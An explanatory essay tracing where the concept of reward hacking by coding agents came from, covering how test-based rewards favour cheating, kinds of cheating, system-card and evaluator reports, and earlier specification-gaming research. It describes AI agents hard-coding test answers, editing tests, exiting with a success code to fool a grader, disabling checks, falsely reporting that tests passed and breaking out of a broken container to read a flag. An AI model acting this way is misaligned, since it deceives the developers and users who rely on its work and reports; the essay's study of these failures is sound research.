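# Reward hacking by coding agents: where the concept came from

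## How coding agents are graded and how they cheat

A coding agent is a language model that writes and edits files, runs programs and reads the results. When a programmer gives it a bug report, the agent searches the project's files, changes some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Developers also use tests to train coding agents, and evaluators use them to rank the agents. Sometimes an agent passes its tests without doing the task, by storing the expected answers in its program, rewriting the tests or interfering with the scoring software. AI laboratories call this reward hacking, which in the broad sense means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted.

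Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) report in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that incomplete tests and small defects in the scoring software still let agents earn full credit for unsolved tasks. In their controlled training runs, the cumulative rate of reward hacking was 36.9% before they began to repair such flaws during training.

### Tests as a reward

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and makes the model more likely to repeat what scored high. The score is called the reward. For conversation, developers often take it from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Code is easier to score because a computer can run it. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes, such as whether a set of tests passes. The grader is whatever assigns the score, whether tests, a scoring program or a judging model. Test-based rewards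 go back at least to CodeRL, a system from 2022. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on building training tasks from existing code, lists CodeRL first in its short history of these rewards.

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The task. The agent receives an instruction, a folder of code and usually some tests that it can run. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, explain how they make such tasks for Alibaba's models. They take a change that programmers made to a public software project, separate the repair from the tests that came with it, and return the project to its broken state. The tests become the grader, provided that they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.
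2. The attempt. The agent works until it submits its code. In training it makes several separate attempts at the same task, and these differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
3. The test run. A script runs the tests on the finished code.
4. The score. If every test passes the reward is 1, otherwise 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a grader of this type that fits on half a page. It copies the model's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a limit of three seconds and returns 1.0 or 0.0.
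5. The update. The training program compares the attempts with one another and adjusts the model so that the better ones become more likely.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, uses a formula for the comparison in step 5. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write it as A = (r − m) / s, where r is the reward of one attempt, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The program then moves on to the next task.

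None of these steps checks how the agent passed. The grader runs only the finished code, so a repair the agent worked out and one it copied from the internet both earn a reward of 1. The reward is therefore a proxy, something developers measure in place of what they want. The Qwen Team hold that every grader anyone can build relies on a proxy, since people rarely spell out all they expect from software until something goes wrong.

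### A worked example: the sum of the digits

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the sum of a number's digits, and the agent can see three tests: 12 gives 3, 305 gives 8 and 99 gives 18. An honest solution splits the number into digits and adds them up. Here is another program that passes:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    known = {12: 3, 305: 8, 99: 18}
    return known.get(n, 0)
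```

The cheating program stores the answers to the three visible tests and returns 0 for everything else. It passes all three tests and gets a reward of 1, as the correct solution does. If the developer also keeps hidden tests, all on other positive numbers, the program fails every one, because the digits of a positive number add up to at least 1.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a measure by subtracting the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible tests. The gap is 0 for the honest program and 100 percentage points, the largest possible, for the stored answers.

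MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that researchers use for training, has only 3.1 tests per task on average, according to Zhang (2026) in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. A later extension has about 105 per task.

On the digit-sum task itself, training doesn't favor either program, because a competent model will pass both ways. It favors storing the answers when solving the task honestly is harder. Suppose that on a difficult task, honest attempts pass 10% of the time and attempts that store the answers pass 90% of the time (the rest contain a slip, such as a typing error). If the model makes ten attempts of each sort, one honest attempt passes and so do nine with stored answers. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every pass gets A = +1 and every failure gets A = −1. A then averages −0.8 for the honest attempts and +0.8 for those with stored answers.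 The update makes the model more likely to store answers, so more of the next group of attempts do so, and the process repeats.

Training can reinforce storing answers even if few attempts do it at first. If 10 of 200 attempts store answers and 9 of those pass, while 19 of the 190 honest attempts pass, then the attempts that store answers make up 5% of all attempts but 32% of the passes. Their average advantage A is about +2.2, compared with −0.1 for the honest attempts.

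Rad and colleagues prove a general version of this. They subtract the pass rate of incorrect answers from the pass rate of correct ones. If the difference is positive, training eliminates incorrect answers, and noise in the grader only slows the process. If it is negative, incorrect answers eventually take over. The same calculation works for any two classes of attempt, and comparing honest work with stored answers gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. They also trained a small model to write Python while deliberately corrupting the reward, and its accuracy on new problems began to fall at about the point where the difference changed sign.

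The argument has two limits. Training can only reinforce what the model tries, so storing answers cannot spread if no attempt ever does it. The pass rates also change during training. If the model gets better at the honest solution, the gap between the pass rates narrows, and once they are equal, training no longer favors stored answers.

Weak tests alone are thus not enough to make cheating grow, and Zhang has some evidence of this. He trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on MBPP with its original tests. The grader did reward wrong programs, and nearly half of the suspect passes he audited in the main model were real bugs. But the share of wrong passes did not grow over 400 training steps, and the models had been producing the same wrong outputs before training began. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts that happened to pass three tests. Zhang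 leaves open whether larger models trained for longer would behave the same way.

### Three kinds of cheating

Special-casing means writing code that returns the right output for the known tests but does not solve the general problem. The digit-sum program above is a pure case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a more complicated one. Anthropic's staff asked an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to write a function that computes integrals, and they planted an error in one of the four tests. The model first wrote a correct solution. When the faulty test kept failing, the model added a branch for each of the four test inputs that returned the expected number directly, then told the user that all tests passed. Zhao and colleagues describe a more laborious case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of test inputs.

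An agent can cheat more directly by editing the tests. On the digit-sum task, an agent whose function returns 0 for 99 could change the third test so that it expects 0. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its records for such edits on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* lists five models that altered test files, for instance to change expected outputs or skip failing tests. The edits didn't raise the models' scores, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

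Grader exploitation means getting a high score by changing, reading or misleading the grader. Editing a test is technically one way of changing the grader, but it is common enough to name separately, so "grader exploitation" here mostly refers to attacks on the scoring system around the tests. The half-page textbook grader is easy to exploit because it returns 1.0 whenever the test process ends with exit code 0, which signals success to the operating system. A solution file that ends the process with that code as soon as the tests load it would get the full reward without any test running.

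CAISI found a similar case in a test of hacking skill. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a specific software flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, which was all the scoring system checked for.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. NIST also describes a case in which a bug made an internal check fail, and OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug. It did not change the tests or store any answers. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides reward hacking into 54 subcategories, and about 39% of its examples still fall under more than one. Agents also look up published solutions. CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and treats it separately from gaming the grader, while the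 Qwen Team counts it as reward hacking.

The Qwen Team ran an automated review of one model's attempts during training. It flagged 30% for fitting the code to visible tests, 3.7% for tampering with tests and 8.3% for tampering with the scoring setup. These attempts passed less often than the model's average of 60%, probably because the team had already closed the loopholes it knew of. The agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those passed 72% of the time. The shares are specific to one model and one reviewer's criteria, but they suggest that the methods an agent tries most often can differ from those that succeed most often.

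### Where people notice it, and who reports it

Developers can catch reward hacking during training, evaluators can catch it in tests before release, and customers can run into it while using the agent. A rate measured in one of these settings does not apply to the others.

In training, a successful cheat earns a reward and so becomes more likely. Usually only the developer can observe this. Anthropic tracked reward hacking in two of its training environments, and the rate varied at least as much by environment as by model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reward hacked in 54% of cases in one environment and 4% in the other, while Claude Opus 4 did so in 15% and 2%.

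An evaluation before release also produces a score, but nobody uses that score to update the model, so it is not a reward. Cheating on the evaluation damages the measurement instead. NIST's *Background* to its findings therefore defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was out of bounds. Anthropic's pre-release tests included tasks that no agent can pass honestly, so every pass shows cheating. Claude Opus 4 used hacks on 51% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 78%.

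Cheating is hardest to study when customers are using the agents. Customers have no hidden tests, and Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now write more code than any developer can properly review, so the visible tests are the main check. Complaints are a poor substitute for hidden tests, because a special case that works on the day of delivery may not draw any. When the Qwen Team analysed conversations between their company's engineers and a coding assistant, about 77% of the engineers' replies were neutral and 20% negative, and most of the negative ones concerned ordinary errors or misunderstandings.

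Most of what outsiders know about training comes from system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The laboratory's own staff write the card, and the laboratory publishes it with the model. The Claude 4 card runs to more than 120 pages. Thirteen of them are about reward hacking, and the rest cover subjects as different as biological weapons and the model's possible welfare. The cards are called "system" cards because a product can include more than one model. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, as *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* explains, covers several models and a router that chooses between them.

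AI labs can see their own training runs, but they also decide what to publish. Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that companies can keep private the evidence that matters most for a release decision. Mistakes can also remain in a system card for months. Anthropic first reported that an instruction against hard-coding cut Claude Opus 4's hacking on impossible tasks to 5%, and later corrected this to 19%. The text under the corrected table still describes a ninefold reduction, although a drop from 51% to 19% is less than threefold.

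An outside evaluator has no product to release and can run rival models through the same tests, but it usually sees only what the models do in those tests. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that, overall, CAISI found successful cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of the records for each type of cheat on two benchmarks, and in 4.8% on the hacking test where GPT-4o flooded the server. They call these lower bounds because their search tool can miss cases. Comparing these rates with Anthropic's 51% reveals little about which models cheat more, because CAISI counted successful cheating on standard tasks, while Anthropic built tasks that could not be solved honestly.

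Zhang chose his main analyses before he had the data and released his tools so that others could repeat the work, but he used very small models. Deshpande and colleagues published 517 records of agents at work for testing whether other models can spot reward hacks. They had Claude Opus 4.5 produce the cheating on request, so the records cannot show how often agents cheat unprompted.

Laboratories began to describe such behaviour as "reward hacking" in 2024 and 2025, and the system cards for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the early cases. AI safety researchers had been using the term since at least 2016, before coding agents of this kind existed, and there is still some dispute about what it covers. Did the laboratories take the concept from that older theory, or did they form it from what their developers and testers found and borrow an existing name?

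## The case that the term was inherited from older theory

AI safety researchers named and defined reward hacking in 2016, years before laboratories reported it in coding agents. One of their examples closely resembles an attack on a test script. Other researchers had seen simpler programs cheat at repairing code, and some of the people behind the early papers went on to work at, or run, the laboratories that now use the term. On this view, developers who saw an agent store the answers to its tests already had a concept for that behavior.

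### The 2016 definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "avoiding reward hacking" as one of five research problems concerning accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that public discussion dwelt too much on extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and they wanted problems that researchers could study on the machine learning systems of the time.

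"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines reward hacking in terms of the objective function, the formula that scores what a system does. Reward hacking becomes possible when the formula has some easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The definition doesn't depend on how the system finds that solution. The digit-sum program with stored answers fits it well, since the program gets the full score and defeats the purpose of the exercise.

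The running example is a robot that cleans offices. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot can close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. Later writers mostly retell these imaginary, slightly whimsical stories, but the chapter on reward hacking opens with a software attack. An agent finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that lets oversized data overwrite other parts of memory, and uses it to obtain an extremely high reward. A coding agent that ends the test process with a success code exploits a test script in much the same way.

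Amodei and colleagues also cited a real case. A genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and mutates candidate designs, was used to design a circuit that kept time. The circuit it produced was a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six general causes of reward hacking and ten possible remedies. These shared causes are its answer to the obvious objection that the cases have little in common and that each one merely shows a designer choosing a bad formula. Grouping the cases this way is the main thing the laboratories could have inherited. It lets a developer who finds stored answers in one program and a tampered test script in another recognize two instances of one problem, rather than two separate bugs, and gives the developer a reason to expect more.

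The origin of the phrase is less clear. Amodei and colleagues put it in quotation marks and credited nobody with coining it. A brief search found no earlier use in this sense, but that is only weak evidence that there was none.

The idea is older than the phrase. Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking "a generalization of the wireheading problem", and theorists had been writing about wireheading for years. Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal, as when a board-game program tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wrote about it in 2011. Everitt and Hutter (2016) addressed it in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in May, one month before *Concrete Problems*. They argued that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a very capable agent an incentive to shortcut its reward sensor. In their alternative,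 the agent uses the reward as information about what it should value, and a constraint on its actions removes that incentive.

Amodei and colleagues extended this idea to cases where nothing interferes with the reward signal. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning might make messes so it can clean them up, even though its sensor works correctly. The broader idea is needed to cover coding agents that write programs with stored answers, because those programs pass the tests without changing them.

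The 2016 chapter by Amodei and colleagues can only loosely be called theory. They described their treatment as exploratory, offered no proofs and called for experiments. If the laboratories inherited anything from it, it was a definition, a way of grouping cases and some memorable stories.

### The boat, the Lego block and the catalogue

Real examples soon became as well known as the robot. The most famous one came from a 2016 OpenAI article by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The boat was supposed to finish the course as quickly as possible, but they trained the agent on the game's points, which it earned by hitting targets along the way. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets again and again.

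*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a fault in reward shaping. Shaping means giving a learner small rewards on the way to a goal, so that it doesn't have to stumble on the whole solution before receiving any reward. Badly chosen small rewards can change which behaviour scores best overall, as they did here.

In a second example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and stacking the block is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped it over, which put the bottom face on top. The designers had measured only one feature of a stacked block and left out others, such as its orientation, so the agent could earn the reward without exploiting a bug.

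Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public catalogue of such cases in 2018. By April 2020 it held around 60, taken from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. She and her colleagues called the behaviour specification gaming, which they defined as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This definition describes mostly the same behaviour as the 2016 definition of reward hacking but doesn't require a reward, and many writers treat the two terms as synonyms.

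The 2020 article comes close to discussing coding agents in two places. First, it describes learners that exploit bugs in a simulator and argues that real tasks have the same weakness. Its example is a traffic management program whose designers might unthinkingly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Second, it describes reward tampering, in which a system changes the reward itself, and imagines an advanced AI that takes over its computer and sets its own reward to a high value.

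Krakovna and colleagues admit they have no objective way to separate a loophole from a brilliant solution. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts in 2016, and distinguish the two only by the designer's intention. NIST used the same criterion in 2025 when it defined cheating by what the evaluator intended. This resemblance is better evidence of inheritance than the shared label, but it is not conclusive, because anyone who thinks carefully about loopholes might arrive at the same criterion.

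### Code-writing programs that cheated before language models

The boat and block examples didn't involve coding, but researchers had also seen programs cheat while repairing code, under conditions very close to those in which coding agents now train.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes about programs that search by imitating natural selection. One of these programs, GenProg, repairs faulty software. It makes many altered copies of a program and runs the tests on each. It then makes more new copies from those that pass more tests, and alters and tests these as well. The number of tests passed thus plays the same role as the reward does for a coding agent.

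In an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the files, so the scoring function had nothing to compare and gave every program full marks. In a third project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever.

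The deleted files are a very close precedent. A code-repair program got a perfect score by destroying the material that the grader relied on, without a language model or any understanding of what a test is. The collection has other close parallels. In a 1997 simulation of aircraft landings, the search found braking forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle stop. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, tested mutants separately and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. He used the same inputs in every test, and the programs evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. A special-cased function likewise treats the known test inputs differently from all others.

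Research on program repair offers some numbers on how common the problem was. *Automated Fixing of Programs with Contracts* (2014) reports that GenProg fixed 52% of 105 bugs, but adds that nobody had systematically investigated how much the result depended on the choice of tests. Qi and colleagues re-examined the 105 bugs in 2015. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) explains that the original count of 55 repairs included any change that passed the tests. Qi and colleagues also required the change to be correct and acceptable to a developer, and argued that GenProg had repaired only 2 bugs by that definition.

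The gap of 53 bugs is success on the visible tests minus success at the real task, the same sort of quantity that *SpecBench* now reports for coding agents. It is not a count of GenProg's attacks on its tests, since many of the faulty repairs may simply have been wrong in ways the tests missed. It also depends on some judgement about what a developer would accept. The 2018 researchers rebuilt GenProg for Java, and their version correctly repaired 5 of 224 bugs, including 4 that no other tool in their comparison repaired.

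These cases show that the behaviour is old, but they are weaker evidence about the concept, because the people who saw them used other names. Lehman and colleagues classed the GenProg stories as "misspecified fitness functions" and cited Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Program repair specialists called it overfitting to the tests. Most of the stories in the collection had never been published together. Researchers told them as funny anecdotes at conferences, patched the loophole and went back to their planned experiments. A research community can see the same failure for twenty years this way without passing on a concept of it. AI safety researchers did something new when they gathered such stories as examples of one problem.

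### What counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the concept a mathematical definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy, and began with the simpler question of when improving the proxy score could make the true result worse.

Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value J is the total reward that it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Take a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies that the agent might follow. The two rewards are hackable on that set if it contains policies π and π′ such that

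J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

The digit-sum task shows how much the set of policies matters. The proxy reward is 1 if the program passes the three visible tests, and the true reward is 1 if the program is right for every positive whole number. Otherwise, each is 0.

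| What the agent submits | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the correct program | 1 | 1 |
| Always the stored answers | 1 | 0 |
| Always a blank file | 0 | 0 |
| The correct program 99% of the time, otherwise a blank file | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Suppose first that the agent can follow only the first three policies. Switching from the correct program to the stored answers lowers the true reward but leaves the proxy at 1. Switching from the blank file to either program raises the proxy and never lowers the true reward. Since no switch raises one reward and lowers the other, the two rewards are unhackable, even though the stored answers are plainly a cheat.

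The fourth policy is an honest agent that occasionally makes a mistake. Adding it makes the two rewards hackable, even though the tests haven't changed. An agent that switches from this policy to the stored answers raises its proxy score from 0.99 to 1, while its true reward falls from 0.99 to 0.

The main theorem generalises this example. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They also assume that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its probabilities. If neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy in the set the same value, then the proxy is hackable whenever it ranks even one pair of those policies differently from the true reward.

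This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for every combination of situation and action, each weighted by how often the policy leads there. Such a sum has one direction of steepest increase, like a tilted plane. If the proxy and the true reward tilt in different directions, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and in an open set of policies the agent can take that step. The only exceptions are planes that tilt the same way, which rank the policies identically, and a flat plane, which is a trivial reward.

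Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies even if we ignore bad policies or very random ones. It holds for the set of all policies whose value is within some small margin of the best, and for the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action. The fourth policy in the table belongs to both kinds of set. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable pair of rewards that rank the policies differently, as long as at least two policies on the list really behave differently. The first three rows of the table are an example.

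Skalse and colleagues stress, however, that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, since the agent may never find the harmful policy. They also concede that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, because it does not distinguish between policies the agent is likely to find and those it is not. For example, a dishwashing agent's reward could count as hackable just because some policy that solves climate change leaves the dishes dirty.

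It is also unclear whether the theorem strictly covers language models. A model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of a text and a possible next word, so it cannot adjust the probability of each next word independently, and the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open set.

The paper by Skalse and colleagues bears on the question of inheritance because it builds on earlier work. It opens with the CoastRunners boat and the circuit that became a radio, and its own worked example is another cleaning robot, this one with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. It also discusses a distinction that Leike and colleagues drew in 2018 between reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, and reward gaming, where it gets an undeserved reward without interfering. Grader exploitation differs from special-casing in much the same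 way.

Second, the paper shows that the formal work is recent. Skalse and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking before one by Pan and colleagues, also from 2022. Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The name was not yet settled either, since another version of Skalse and colleagues' paper is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. The term could have reached the laboratories from 2016 onwards, but the mathematics was only about two years old when system cards first mentioned reward hacking.

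### Reward models as a possible go-between

Developers of language models knew of a related problem well before they had coding agents. The reward models used to train conversational models predict people's preferences imperfectly, and a language model trained against one for long enough learns to exploit the reward model's errors. The same thing had happened in robotics in 2017, when a simulated hand trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

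Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

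They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model as it is, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original behaviour (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The number α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly the exploitation of errors pulls it down.

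With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, the best of about 22,000, it drops to 0.75. Beyond the peak, more selection makes the answers worse even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with a logarithm fitted best. Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the decline.

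This is arguably a more direct source of the laboratories' usage than the cleaning robot. It concerns language models and reinforcement learning, and the engineers who trained conversational models dealt with it daily. When laboratories began to train models on code and tests, they would already have had a name for scores rising while answers got worse.

Personal connections also suggest that the term was inherited. John Schulman co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the 2022 study, and Amodei became the chief executive of Anthropic. Both must have known the phrase before it appeared in any system card, although this does not show who chose the wording of the cards.

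But the reward-model usage itself draws on the older one. Gao and colleagues mostly wrote of "overoptimization". They used "reward hacking" when placing their work in the literature, where they described overoptimization as a special case of specification gaming, "also known as reward hacking", and cited Krakovna's catalogue, Lehman's anecdotes and Skalse's theory. They also described overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a limited set of samples. GenProg's faulty repairs fit that description, with the tests as the samples. If laboratory engineers picked up the term from work on reward models, they were still drawing indirectly on the older source.

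The behaviour differs as well. In the 2022 experiments, optimisation moved the language model towards unusual answers that the reward model had not learned to judge. Gao and colleagues mention very long answers as a problem they had seen elsewhere. The language model did not interfere with the reward model, and they thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation. They warned that their formulas might break down once models became capable of it. An agent that edits its tests is already manipulating its evaluation, so its behaviour is closer to the buffer overflow of 2016 than to anything the reward-model curves describe.

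Capability also seems to affect reward-model exploitation and test-editing differently. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. NIST cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more often on impossible versions of coding tasks. The two results are hard to compare, since the first involves only two sizes of an old model and the second measures cheating on a test rather than drift during training. Still, they give little reason to think of test-editing as reward-model exploitation in a new setting.

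People who train language models therefore probably picked up the term from work on reward models, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. The 2016 paper matches what coding agents do more closely than that work does.

### Who cites whom

By 2024 the various uses of the term had merged. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from April, retells the story of the cleaning robot, which now knocks a towel over itself so that it can no longer see the mess. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey from August, attributes reward hacking to faults in reward models, then illustrates it with a cleaning robot that turns off its sensors. In November, Weng's survey *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added software examples. It lists models that modify unit tests to pass coding tasks alongside models that echo a user's preferences, and treats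 both as obstacles to deploying more autonomous AI systems.

*Reward hacking*, a lecture from a 2025 course on trustworthy AI, covers both reward models that favour long answers and OpenAI's o1 hacking the software that ran its tasks. Its reading list includes Weng's survey and the paper by Gao and colleagues. A student would get the impression that reward hacking is a single subject with a continuous history.

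Research papers from 2025 and 2026 also draw on older work, including some papers that are not about code. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) takes its central distinction, between doing a task better and controlling how it is measured, from Orseau and Ring and from Everitt and Hutter. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces concern about reward hacking to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and names the study by Gao and colleagues as its closest experimental forerunner.

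The best-known official statement comes from NIST, whose November 2025 account of cheating in evaluations opens with the remark that AI researchers "have long known" that AI systems can find and exploit loopholes in their tasks. The account then introduces reward hacking as a problem of reinforcement learning and applies the term to training on coding tasks. NIST has no stake in which laboratory or research group gets credit for the idea, so its remark is more valuable than a similar one from a participant. But the remark is one sentence of background, and it shows only that researchers knew of the problem, not that the developers of coding agents learned of it from them.

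A citation alone can't show whether the cited work inspired the research. An author can observe a behaviour in the laboratory and add the 2016 reference only when the paper is nearly finished, and the published text will look the same either way. The mention of Wiener is an extreme case because he wrote more than half a century before the first known use of "reward hacking". His appearance in a 2026 paper shows what its authors now regard as the origin of their subject, but not how the term reached them.

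Using an old example can also make a new observation look more like the old theory than it is. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the term's different meanings, describes a paper about language models that cheat at chess. The paper introduced specification gaming with examples in which training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, then tested already trained models without examining their training. The essay does not call this an error, but it points out that a reader could easily conclude that faulty training rewards had caused the cheating, which the experiment did not investigate.

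Documents from before the event avoid this problem and are the strongest part of the case. The buffer overflow of 2016 and the deleted files in Lehman's collection of 2018 cannot be later additions. They prove that the concept and a close precedent were available to anyone at a laboratory who looked. They don't prove that the developers looked, and NIST's own wording leaves room for doubt. Shortly after noting what researchers had long known, NIST reports that developers training language models on complex tasks "have begun to encounter reward hacking".

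## The case that the concept came from surprises in training and testing

The rival view is that engineers and testers at a handful of organisations noticed odd behaviour between September 2024 and June 2025 and recorded it. They called it reward hacking because the term was already in use, but they learned what it meant for a coding agent from their own transcripts.

The first reports are short and have dates, so their wording is a fair test of whether the concept came from surprises in training and testing. Engineers who already had a definition would probably state or cite it and use the term consistently, while those working from cases would hedge, change what they meant by the term as new cases came in, and define it late.

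### A broken container at OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) published the earliest of these reports, the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It had trained both models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Staff tested them on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the contestant must break into a vulnerable system and read a hidden piece of text, the flag. In some challenges, the target runs in a container, a sealed-off environment for software.

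Section 4.2.1 of the card is titled "Observation of Reward Hacking on Cybersecurity Task". The text below puts "reward hacking" in quotation marks and explains it as cases where "the model found an easier way to accomplish goals in underspecified tasks", or in tasks that bugs should have made impossible. OpenAI cited no source for the term there, although the card has numbered references for many smaller points.

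In the case OpenAI described, a bug kept the target's container from starting. The model, o1-preview, scanned the network for the target and found that a misconfiguration gave access to the program controlling the containers on the testing machine. It used that program to start a new copy of the broken container with a command that printed the flag.

OpenAI attributed the behaviour to better reasoning. The o1 models were better than GPT-4o at breaking a task into parts and revising a plan that had failed, and the same skills made reward hacking more common. OpenAI did not mention a reward or a scoring formula in its explanation. In the 2016 account, the problem starts with the designer's formula, whereas here it starts with a broken machine and a model able to work around it. The company also called the episode benign, because exploring a faulty system is what it expects of a model asked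 to administer one.

A footnote in the same card shows how loose the category still was. OpenAI remarked that most of the solutions the o1 models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was supposed to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. Although these shortcuts were also easier ways to reach a goal, OpenAI scored them as successes and did not call them reward hacking.

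OpenAI (2024) issued a second card on 5 December, for the finished o1 model, with one sentence on reward hacking. Staff had not observed in o1 the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that they had seen in o1-preview. The term no longer appeared in quotation marks. OpenAI did not explain why the behaviour had apparently stopped. If better reasoning brings more reward hacking, as the September card suggested, o1 should if anything have done more of it. But OpenAI had revised its evaluation method in the meantime, so o1 may have been tested on fewer broken machines.

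The December sentence fits the surprise view well. At the end of 2024, OpenAI was treating reward hacking as something one model had done in one kind of test. If OpenAI had been applying a general theory, it would have had reason to expect reward hacking to recur in another form, and to tell its readers so.

### A copied model and some suspiciously fast code

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous, reported another case in late 2024. It occurred in RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. In one task, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further. The scoring program times the script and compares the resulting model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of a reference model. The script that o1-preview wrote skipped the training. It copied the reference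 model and added random noise to the weights to imitate fine-tuning.

The noise did not improve the score, because the comparison tolerates small differences but does not require any, so an exact copy would have passed. In older cases, such as the circling boat and GenProg's empty list, the score favoured the odd behaviour. Here the noise only made the copy look like honest work, which suggests that o1-preview had picked up some idea of what an evaluator would expect to see. A single case cannot establish that. The prompt asked for fine-tuning, and a language model may write something that resembles fine-tuning simply because the prompt makes such code likely.

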